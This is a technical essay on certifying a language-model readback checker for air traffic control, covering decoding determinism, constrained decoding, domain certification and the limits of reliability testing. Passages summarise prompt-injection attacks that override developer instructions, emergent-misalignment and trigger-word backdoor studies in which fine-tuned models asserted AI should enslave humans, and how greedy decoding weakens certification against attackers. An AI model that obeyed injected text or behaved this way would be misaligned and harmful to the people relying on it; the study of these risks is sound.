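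Even changes a reader would barely notice alter what the model receives. *perturber* (2026), which describes software for making such edits, gives an example in which extra spaces turn seven tokens into nine. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's formatting changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Those models are older, but the result is still a good reason to keep the format of the checker's prompt fixed.

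Sampling does not seem to be the main cause of this sensitivity to wording. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) studied systems in which a model decides whether to look up documents before answering. Rewording the question often reversed the decision at every temperature from 0 to 1. *SPENCE* (2026) found the same trend at temperatures of 0 and 1 when models turned paraphrased questions into database queries. That is a fairly narrow task, so narrowness alone may not remove the problem either.

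### Between the tested inputs

A fixed program can be hard to predict if nobody knows the rule it follows. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can infer that it will hold five. Similarly, testing a conventional readback checker on a few flight levels can show how it will handle the rest, because it uses the same comparison for all of them. But a test of a language model shows only how it responds to one exact sequence of tokens. If a readback has five parts and pilots can phrase each in six ways, one instruction has 7,776 possible readbacks. A model that catches the incorrect level "one one zero" in one of them could miss it in another.

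To take an extreme case, a checksum program always gives the same number for the same file, but changing one letter may give a completely different number, and a thousand known results would not help anyone guess the next. Language models are far more regular, as shown by how well their average accuracy holds up when prompts are reworded, but nobody has described where each regularity stops.

Yu and colleagues sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly by the gap in score between its two most probable answers. Editing the questions caused the most new errors in the quarter with the smallest gaps. A wide gap on a tested exchange is therefore some evidence that the model will answer correctly in similar exchanges, but it does not limit how much changing one word can move the scores.

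Discussions of certification often confuse this sensitivity with randomness. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026) says that classical software gives the same outputs for the same inputs but deep-learning models do not, and lists small changes in lighting and noise among his reasons. But a photograph taken in different light is a different input. A deterministic model, which gives each photograph the same label on every run, could still label two photographs of the same object differently.

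A deterministic checker therefore still has a failure probability. The only randomness is in which exchange comes next, and engineers have to estimate F from a sample of exchanges, just as they would for a checker that samples its answers.

### Testing and investigation

Repeatable output makes a checker's error rate easier to estimate. One run shows how a deterministic checker handles a test exchange. If a sampling checker has a 1% chance of error on that exchange, 100 runs still have a 37% chance of showing no error.

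Repeatable output helps even more after an update. Suppose engineers keep 10,000 recorded exchanges, and a sampling checker has two possible answers and a 1% chance of error on each exchange. If they run the same version twice, about 198 answers will differ by chance, and a change caused by the update would be hard to find among them. With a deterministic checker, two runs of the same version never differ, so any difference between the old and new versions' answers comes from the update.

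The flight-plan failure shows how repeatability helps investigators. The first log entries recorded little more than the shutdown. From more detailed logs, the manufacturer saw that one message was arriving repeatedly, and engineers could restore the system after setting it aside. NATS later established that six attributes of the plan had to coincide to cause the failure. It also found that the requirements included logic to handle the problem, but the manufacturer had inadvertently left that logic out of the code. A correction was in place about three weeks after the incident.

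Investigators could replay a readback checker's mistake just as reliably, and could change the exchange one word at a time to see which words mattered. But they would find no missing line of code. Engineers might retrain the model on similar exchanges, but this could change its answers to others, so they would have to rerun the whole recorded set. In an audit, too, a replay can confirm that the checker on record gave the recorded answer, but it does not show why.

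### The case for keeping the randomness

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic output is the wrong goal for language models because reducing a model's probabilities to one answer hides its uncertainty. They tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, each in its original wording and three altered forms, and compared one greedy answer with a majority vote among ten sampled answers. With greedy decoding, a Claude model kept 79% to 82% of its original accuracy on the altered inputs, compared with 85% to 91% with voting.

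The preprint is polemical, and its result may not carry over to the readback checker. When the answer is a single token, a vote among many samples tends to pick the most probable token, which greedy decoding picks directly. On exchange B, where the right answer has a probability of 0.4, adding samples makes the vote more likely to return the wrong answer. Voting helps more when a model writes out its reasoning first, because different lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer.

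A one-token checker computes the probabilities of its possible answers on every run, so a deterministic program can also read its uncertainty without sampling. These probabilities are an imperfect guide to accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that when Qwen3-14B gave its chosen answer a probability of about 46%, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions but only 34% of the time on the more heavily edited ones. For a model that reasons at length, a practical way to find doubtful cases is to sample several complete responses and compare them. Engineers can make the whole procedure repeatable, including the vote among responses, if the random numbers come from recorded seeds.

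Joshi and colleagues also warn that greedy tests miss rare but dangerous outputs. This objection is serious if the deployed system samples its outputs. An output with a probability of 0.001 for a given input has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent draws, and a greedy test would probably never show it. If the deployed system is also greedy, that output will not appear for that input. The tests therefore have to use the same decoding as the deployed system. Joshi and colleagues still call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for checking updates.

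Randomness does not in itself rule out assurance. Engineers accept physical parts that fail at random if failures are rare enough and the rest of the system can tolerate them. Camacho proposes treating AI components the same way, with limits on their outputs, redundancy and continued revalidation. This approach does not depend on repeatable output. Evidence-based licensure, described by IDA, a US defence research organisation, does not depend on it either. Under this approach, an authority licenses a system for use within limits identified during testing.

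A sampling checker could have one advantage over a deterministic one. If its chance of error were at most one in 1,000 on every exchange, its failure rate could not exceed one in 1,000, whatever the traffic. A deterministic checker that gets even one exchange wrong has no such limit, because that exchange might become common. In the example with A and B, the worst possible traffic gives a failure rate of 0.6 with sampling and 1 with greedy decoding. But the limit would also have to hold for untested exchanges, and engineers know no more about those with a sampling checker than with a deterministic one.

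## How can a model's task be narrowed, and what does each method guarantee?

Engineers can narrow a readback checker's task with instructions, training, filters on its input and rules for its output. Some of these restrictions only make unwanted output less likely, while others make it impossible. Even under the strictest restriction, the model can still give a wrong answer from the allowed set.

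### Instructions in the prompt

The weakest method is an instruction in the prompt. Engineers could tell the checker to compare two transmissions and reply only with "match", "mismatch" or "unclear". This raises the scores of those three words, but every other token remains available, so the model may still add an explanation or reply "correct".

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six models with publicly available weights to answer questions in a set format, such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. When the format was requested only in the prompt, just 55.7% of the outputs were valid. A checker that only has to output one word would probably produce valid output far more often, because that format is much easier. But engineers would know only how often it did so on the prompts they had tried.

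The model also receives the transcripts in the same stream of tokens as the instruction, so words in a transcript can compete with the instruction. Attackers exploit this by writing text that overrides the developer's instructions. According to *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the evidence for the usual safeguards covers only existing attacks, and attackers have got round many of these safeguards shortly after release.

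### Training on the task

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. For the checker, these would be thousands of exchanges, each labelled with the right answer. Training adjusts the weights until those answers become very likely, which usually improves accuracy on similar exchanges. Nobody can verify from the weights that the model has lost any of its other abilities, and the training can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the task.

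The best-known example is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful replies to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such replies. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was nearly absent in weaker models, but the rate of harmful replies reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

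Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. The effect was stronger when a question's format resembled that of the training data. The researchers also trained models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular word, so tests that never used the word would have missed the misbehavior.

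Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is enough, because task performance kept improving while misalignment grew. The findings on model size also conflict. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the consistent cases were models with more than 200 billion weights, but Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who saw the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion.

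Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data has broad effects. Its benchmark tests each model before and after fine-tuning and pairs every harmful dataset with a harmless one, because a single safety score cannot show what the fine-tuning changed.

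A readback checker would learn from correct answers, so the models trained on secure code are the closer comparison, and their results are reassuring. But harmless data can have side effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird taxonomy unexpectedly changed the identity that models took on. Small models also often learn from the outputs of larger ones. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences written by a misaligned one. The new model could become misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

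If the checker can return only three words, it cannot give anyone violent advice. A side effect of training could still change which word it returns, and engineers would notice only if their tests included the affected exchanges.

Another option is to train a small model from scratch on only readbacks. It could not explain how to commit tax fraud, because it would never have seen text about tax. It would also lack the exposure to varied phrasing that made a language model attractive. In a toy experiment by Emde and colleagues, a small model that had learned only to sort whole numbers completed 60% to 67% of its test sequences correctly, compared with 91% to 93% for a model that had learned four tasks. The comparison probably overstates how much narrow data reduces accuracy, since the second model was also larger and had four times as many training examples.

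### Filters on the input

An input filter limits what the model receives. It could be an ordinary program that passes a transcript only if every word is on an approved list and the callsign belongs to a flight in the sector. Engineers can trace such a program to its requirements, and it guarantees that the model never receives a transcript that breaks these rules.

The filter cannot guarantee that the transcript is right. If a pilot says "one one zero" and the speech recognition software writes "one two zero", the transcript passes every rule, and the checker returns "match" for words the pilot never spoke. A strict filter also rejects good readbacks, such as "down to one two zero" if "down" is not on the list. Engineers could replace the list with a trained classifier that accepts more variety, but they would lose the guarantee because the classifier would have an error rate of its own.

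### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding limits a model's output using a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text. Before each token, a program called a parser checks the text so far against the grammar and works out which tokens may come next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest to add up to 1. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an early description of the method, notes that it works with any way of choosing tokens, including greedy decoding, as long as the software can access the token probabilities.

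Suppose the readback checker worked in two stages. The language model would rewrite each transmission in a standard form, and an ordinary program would compare the two results. A small grammar for altitude instructions could have three rules:

- An instruction is a direction, then "flight level", then three digits.
- A direction is "climb" or "descend".
- A digit is any word from "zero" to "nine".

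If we treat "flight level" and each of the other words as one token, the parser works like this:

| Text so far | Tokens the parser allows next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "climb", "descend" |
| descend | "flight level" |
| descend flight level | "zero" to "nine" |
| descend flight level one | "zero" to "nine" |
| descend flight level one two | "zero" to "nine" |
| descend flight level one two zero | the token that ends the text |

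The grammar allows exactly 2 × 10³, or 2,000, texts. The model cannot leave out a digit or add a comment.

Now suppose the controller has said "descend flight level one two zero". At the first step, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, "climb" 0.3 and "descend" 0.2. If p(v) is the model's probability for a token v, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

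p′(v) = p(v) / Z, where Z = Σ p(u) over all u in A

Here Z is 0.5, so "climb" rises to 0.6 and "descend" to 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses "climb", and the finished text may well be "climb flight level one two zero", which follows the grammar but is the opposite of what the controller said. If the pilot has also misheard and reads back "climb", the two standard forms match, and the comparison program does not detect the error.

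Without the constraint, the model would have started a sentence with "The", and the comparison program would have rejected it. The constraint hid this failure. Engineers can still detect some hidden failures by recording Z. A low value means that the model would probably have written something else without the constraint, so the checker could return "unclear" whenever Z falls below a threshold.

*ChopChop* (2025) defines two properties that engineers can try to prove about constrained decoding. Constrained decoding is sound if every text it produces satisfies the rules, and complete if it can produce every text that satisfies them. Both are properties of the parser and the decoder, which are conventional software, and neither concerns whether the text matches what the controller said.

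The guarantee of form also holds only if the model finishes its output. In Lee and colleagues' tests, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Some of the rest were probably invalid because they reached their length limit before they were complete. The altitude grammar avoids this problem because all its texts have the same short length.

### Does constrained decoding reduce accuracy?

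Lee and colleagues tested six open models, which answered 61.5% of questions correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced that format by blocking tokens. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format rather than enforcing it. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss.

Newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but enforcing one could still reduce accuracy. When the decoder forced GPT-5.4 nano to write in XML, another data format, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 percentage points because it filled the answer field with remarks about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation.

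Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Constrained Decoding*. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding in their tests of open models. They also prove that it cannot lower the chance of the right answer if the constraint allows that answer. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Constrained decoding divides each of these by the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step, which is never more than 1, so the product stays the same or grows. With greedy decoding, if the right text has the top-scoring token at every step, the model still produces it when other tokens are blocked.

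The two studies count failures differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues tried to find the answer even in badly formed output. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they could not extract it, so enforcing the format could raise measured accuracy more in their study. Neither count quite suits a readback checker, because software can detect malformed output and hand the case to the controller.

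The proof's condition is easy to violate. If the controller says "maintain flight level one two zero", the altitude grammar cannot express this, and the model must write "climb" or "descend". An incomplete grammar forces errors that an unconstrained model might not have made.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers. When the task was to join the last letters of eight names, for example, they allowed only eight-letter answers. Engineers could similarly limit the altitude grammar to levels that the control centre uses, which would exclude "nine nine nine" but not "one one zero".

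Blocking tokens one step at a time can also distort a model's output probabilities. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar requires any string that starts with 0 to consist entirely of zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. However, the model starts with 0 half the time and can then write only zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. The other 16 strings keep their original probability of 1/32. No valid string has become less likely, which is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, but 00000 has gained all the probability of the blocked strings. A checker that returns one token avoids this problem because it has no later steps.

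*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that, with small models, constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a basic prompt on school mathematics problems and produced fewer usable correct answers than an optimised prompt. A grammar with three rules should slow decoding much less. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that, in code generation, constraints that fit the target helped a small model more than a large one, which is encouraging for a checker that has to run on its own machine.

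### A closed list of answers

The strictest method is to restrict the model to a fixed list of outputs that people have approved in advance, such as the checker's three answers. The decoder compares the answers' scores and returns the answer with the highest, so no prompt, attack or side effect of training can produce a fourth. The same method works for longer messages if the model outputs the number of a prewritten sentence.

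A valid answer can still be a guess. Lee and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, a small model that answered 22.9% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly in free text, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its score rose with some formats, but the researchers attribute this to the narrower choice of answers and see no sign of better reasoning.

The model also has to choose "unclear" when neither of the other answers fits. If a pilot replies in French, the list guarantees that the checker will return one of the three allowed words, but that word could be "match".

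### Certifying that a model stays on topic

A closed list does not suit a system that has to write its own sentences, such as one that answers medical questions. For these systems, Emde and colleagues propose domain certification, a mathematical guarantee that limits the probability of off-topic responses whatever the prompt. This certification does not involve a regulator.

Let L(y | x) be the probability that a model L writes the response y to the prompt x. The researchers collect in a set F the off-topic responses that could do harm or that somebody might want to extract. Harmless nonsense can stay out of F. A model has an atomic certificate for one response y if

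L(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

It has a domain certificate if a single limit holds for all of F:

L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

"Every prompt" includes those that an attacker has designed.

Each limit applies to a single response, so the chance of getting any of the forbidden responses could be as high as the sum of their limits. F is also far too large to list, so the researchers calculate certificates for a finite sample of off-topic responses. For a service that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate one response from such a sample per year, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹. This is enough if the sample contains one response. With 1,000, it would guarantee only that the expected number of these responses stays below about 315 a year, although the real number would probably be far lower.

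Their algorithm, VALID, adds a small guide model G that has learned only from on-topic text. G gives each response a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. The system then works as follows:

1. L draws a response y at random, according to its probabilities.
2. The system calculates log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) and compares it with kN, where N is the number of tokens in y and k is a threshold set by the engineers.
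3. If the result is no greater than kN, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise L draws again. After T failed attempts, the system abstains.

On-topic responses tend to get fairly similar probabilities from the two models. An off-topic response that is likely under L is usually very unlikely under G, so its ratio is high and it fails the test. If M(y | x) is the probability that the whole system returns y, then

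M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x

The limit holds because, with one attempt, the system returns an accepted response with probability L(y | x), which the test ensures is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). It returns a rejected response with probability zero. Each further attempt can add at most the same amount, which gives the factor T. The limit does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker cannot raise it by changing the prompt.

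In one of the researchers' examples, L gives every token a probability of 0.1 in two ten-token responses, while G gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic response and 0.01 in the off-topic one. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of L's probability to G's is 1 per token for the on-topic response and about 3.3 for the off-topic one, so with k = 2 the system accepts the first and rejects the second. With one attempt, the probability of the off-topic response is at most 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. For a single-token response, the same figures give a limit of 0.04, which offers little protection.

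### What certification costs in refused answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. L was a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights for the first two domains and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion for the third. These models date from 2024, but the proof holds for any model. The guide models had only 34 to 184 million weights. For the medical system, the off-topic sample was answers to general-knowledge questions. When they set k so that the system refused 10% of on-topic responses, 95% of off-topic responses had limits below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three domains.

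Stricter limits cause more refusals. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic response in the sample, the medical system refused about 15% of on-topic responses. The researchers also used PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and scored a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer and VALID accepted a full response containing it. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the refusals at many settings and loosened the limit only slightly.

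Results were much worse on a set of medical exam questions. The score was 37.1% even with a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers attribute this to the difference between these questions and the guide model's training data.

VALID does not check whether a response is true. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a guide model may fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so "climb" could pass in place of "descend". The guide model is also not given the question. In their example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but the system might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. VALID would do little for the readback checker, because all three of the checker's answers are on topic.

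### What greedy decoding does to the bound

The bound limits how often L produces a particular response when it samples at random. With greedy decoding, L always produces the same response to a given prompt, even if that response has a low probability.

Suppose engineers switch L to greedy decoding and leave the test unchanged. An off-topic response with a limit of 10⁻¹⁴ passes if L gives it a lower probability, but greedy decoding can still select it, because the top token at each step may have a low probability when many others are almost as likely. The system would then return that response every time someone sent the same prompt, although the formula gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁴.

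Greedy decoding also removes an obstacle for attackers. Emde and colleagues explain that an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the forbidden response unlikely enough to pass the test. Such a response rarely appears under sampling, but greedy decoding produces it as long as each of its tokens is the top-scoring one at that step.

Engineers can repair the calculation by using the probabilities of the greedy system itself, which are 1 for the response it writes and 0 for all others. The test then becomes

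G(y) ≥ 2^(−kN)

VALID is now an ordinary output filter. It accepts a response if G's probabilities for the response's tokens have a geometric mean of at least 2^(−k). In the example above, k = 2 sets the threshold at 0.25, so the filter rejects both responses. With k = 5, the threshold is about 0.03, so the filter accepts the on-topic response (0.05 per token) and rejects the off-topic one (0.01 per token).

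No prompt can ever produce a response that fails this test, which is a stronger guarantee than before. If a response passes, the formula gives a limit of 1 or more, which guarantees nothing. Further attempts don't help, because L would write the same response again. Sampling with recorded seeds would keep the original bound and still give repeatable output, provided that nobody who writes prompts can predict or choose the seeds.

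### An operational design domain for readbacks

All these methods require somebody to describe the task first. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that the guidelines the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is developing rely on an operational design domain but do not specify how to define one. They propose defining it in a table and apply this method to an airborne collision avoidance system. Such a system works mainly from quantities like distance and speed, and a table can give the minimum and maximum value of each.

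A table for the readback checker might look like this, with invented values:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One sector of one control centre | Yes |
| Callsign | A flight on the sector's current list | Yes |
| Length | At most 200 tokens for both transmissions | Yes |
| Values | Flight levels 060 to 240 in steps of ten, headings 001 to 360, speeds 160 to 300 knots | Yes, if the transcript is right |
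| Instructions | One to three, each giving a level, heading or speed, with no conditions attached | Mostly |
| Sound | No clipped or overlapping speech | Partly |
| Language | English, apart from greetings | Partly |
| Type of reply | A readback, and not a question or request | Not reliably |
| Wording | Standard phraseology and its ordinary variations | No |

The term "ordinary variations" has no clear boundary. "Down to one two zero" surely counts as one, but "twelve thousand" is harder to classify. It refers to roughly the same height but a different pressure setting, so a controller might treat it as an error. Engineers could decide in advance how to classify both phrases, but pilots will keep using others.

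Spoken language causes other difficulties. "Confirm one two zero?" contains the right level but is a question. "One one zero, correction, one two zero" is a good readback even though it contains a wrong level. "Same level as before" refers to a level that neither transcript contains. "To" and "two" sound alike, so the speech recognition software may add or drop a digit. A table can exclude any of these cases that somebody has anticipated, but a program then has to recognise them.

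A description of a task in words can also fail to match the training data. Emde and colleagues used two sets of questions that could both be called "medical questions", but when the guide model had learned from one set, the system rejected many answers from the other.

Engineers could avoid these problems by defining the domain purely by form, with a grammar that lists every accepted phrase and an input filter that enforces it exactly. With 19 levels, two directions and one phrasing for each, there are 38 level instructions and 1,444 pairs of instruction and readback, ignoring callsigns. Testing a deterministic checker would take only one run per pair. But a conventional program of a few lines could compare the same pairs, and a reviewer could trace it to its requirement.

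The language model is therefore useful mainly for phrases that the grammar leaves out. To include those, engineers have to define the domain by meaning, for instance as any wording a controller would understand as a readback of a level. A conventional program cannot enforce that definition, and two controllers reading the same transcript may disagree about whether the wording meets it.

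## How much evidence can testing and proof supply?

An operational design domain defined by meaning contains more exchanges than anyone can list, so engineers can only run the checker on a sample and reason from the results. Claiming a lower failure rate requires a larger sample.

### Counting failure-free tests

Let p be the probability that the checker fails on an exchange drawn at random from its traffic, which is the failure rate F defined earlier. The chance that it gets n such exchanges right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, this chance falls to 5% after 2,995 exchanges. A checker that fails at least once in a thousand exchanges would therefore pass a test of that length no more than 5% of the time. If the checker does pass, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less often than that. For any other p, the number of tests is

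n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The 95% means that the test would pass a checker this bad at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this checker is good enough, which also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
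| 10⁻⁶ | about 3.0 million | about 4.74 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 billion | about 4.74 billion |

The last column allows one failure, so (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ must be at most 0.05, which takes about 58% more tests than allowing none. Engineers have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan 2,995 tests, see one failure and then extend the run to 4,742 tests, a checker with a failure rate of 0.001 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

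Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, whereas demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

### What the count assumes

Each test has to be an independent draw from the operational profile. Exchanges picked at random from a sector's recordings would come close. A hundred rewordings of one exchange are not independent, and neither are a hundred exchanges with the same crew, since the accent and the radio stay the same. Difficult cases that engineers invent are useful for finding faults, but nobody knows how often they occur in real traffic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a reliability figure describes software in one environment. At the time, nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another. A result from one control centre therefore doesn't establish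 the failure rate at another.

The count is also right only if the judge can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. If the judge notices only nine failures in ten, the number of tests needed grows by a ninth. Errors that the judge shares with the checker are a worse problem. A judge who reads only the transcript will usually miss the same speech recognition errors as the checker, so judges have to listen to the recording. The judge's error rate must also be lower than the rate claimed for the checker. If the judge mislabels one exchange in 1,000, a test of 30,000 exchanges would contain about 30 wrong labels, and people would have to review every disagreement to separate the checker's mistakes from the judge's.

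Finally, the model must stay the same. Frozen weights meet this condition whether or not the checker samples its answers, but testing must start again after retraining. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to conventional software. A bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and the only way they see to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

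### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this arithmetic to aircraft. They considered a requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight be at most 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Software that just met this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so a real test would take longer.

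The two NASA researchers then looked for ways around the problem. Engineers can measure how a program improves as they remove its faults and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

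Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But engineers need evidence that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely, even if the teams work separately.

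Butler and Finelli found one exception, a slow system that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds and the system receives one input a month in use, the expected test time falls to 16 days. It rises to 31.7 years with one input an hour, and to about 1,900 years with one a minute, which would be plausible for a readback checker. They warn that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs 20 seconds to judge each exchange, the 1,900 years becomes about 380,000.

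Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating how a test should change someone's beliefs. If an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers must first observe a billion hours without one.

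### Evidence from before the test

Observers usually know something before a test begins, and Littlewood and Strigini asked how much that knowledge could help. A developer might point out that the same methods have always produced good software. If n earlier projects all succeeded and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product falls short. This calculation assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones. In another of their examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours but the test lasts only 1,000 hours, so the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the product meets the goal.

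In their later reply, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini endorse the argument described earlier, that good development practice is evidence of perfection and not of any particular failure rate. This makes prior evidence more useful, because it can support a strong claim without a measured failure rate. According to their 1993 paper, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. Someone who is 90% sure that the software will never fail can make the same claim for the fleet.

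Testing then adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program is perfect, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it fails in the next 1,000 hours is at most about 2.6%, whatever its failure rate if it is imperfect. A program with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a low rate is unlikely to fail soon. The observer who knew nothing would still put the chance at 50%.

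A language model with known errors cannot use this argument, so its safety case must rest on a measured failure rate. Evidence from earlier models could still support a modest rate, but someone would have to show that those models are similar enough to the new one.

Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a numerical limit on what testing can show, although others had attributed figures such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to them. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. By 2011, faster computers had made long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation and the judge could be trusted. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Developers who only follow a standard that doesn't require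 such figures may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

None of this is enough to support the most demanding claims. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures but finds that limit too weak for avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

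The analysis itself may also be wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) says this happens often with claims that accidents are very improbable. If there is one chance in 1,000 that an assumption behind a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹ is false, and the true rate would then be 10⁻⁵, the expected rate is more than ten times the claimed one.

### How many readbacks would the checker need?

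The readback checker may not need to meet such a claim, because a missed error does not always cause harm. In an invented example, a sector has 60 readbacks an hour, and one in 100 is faulty. The controller misses one faulty readback in ten, and one undetected error in 1,000 leads to a hazardous event. Without a checker, there are 6 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous events per hour. If the regulator tolerates 10⁻⁷ per hour, the rate used for hazardous failures of aircraft systems, the checker may miss at most one in 600 of the errors that reach it. Showing this takes about 1,800 failure-free tests.

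The number depends heavily on what surrounds the checker:

| Situation | Largest tolerable miss rate | Failure-free tests on faulty readbacks | Time for one sector to supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller still listens and catches nine errors in ten | 1 in 600 | about 1,800 | 4 months |
| The controller relies on the checker | 1 in 6,000 | about 18,000 | 3.4 years |
| The controller relies on the checker, and the regulator counts every missed error as a hazardous event | 1 in 6 million | about 18 million | 3,400 years |

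Only faulty readbacks can show how often the checker misses an error. Finding 1,800 of them means listening to about 180,000 exchanges, which takes 1,000 hours at 20 seconds each. Engineers can't use the checker to find them, because it would leave out the errors it misses. They could make faulty readbacks by changing digits in correct ones, but the result would then depend on their guess about how pilots make mistakes. False alarms are much easier to measure, because 99 exchanges in 100 have a correct readback that could trigger one.

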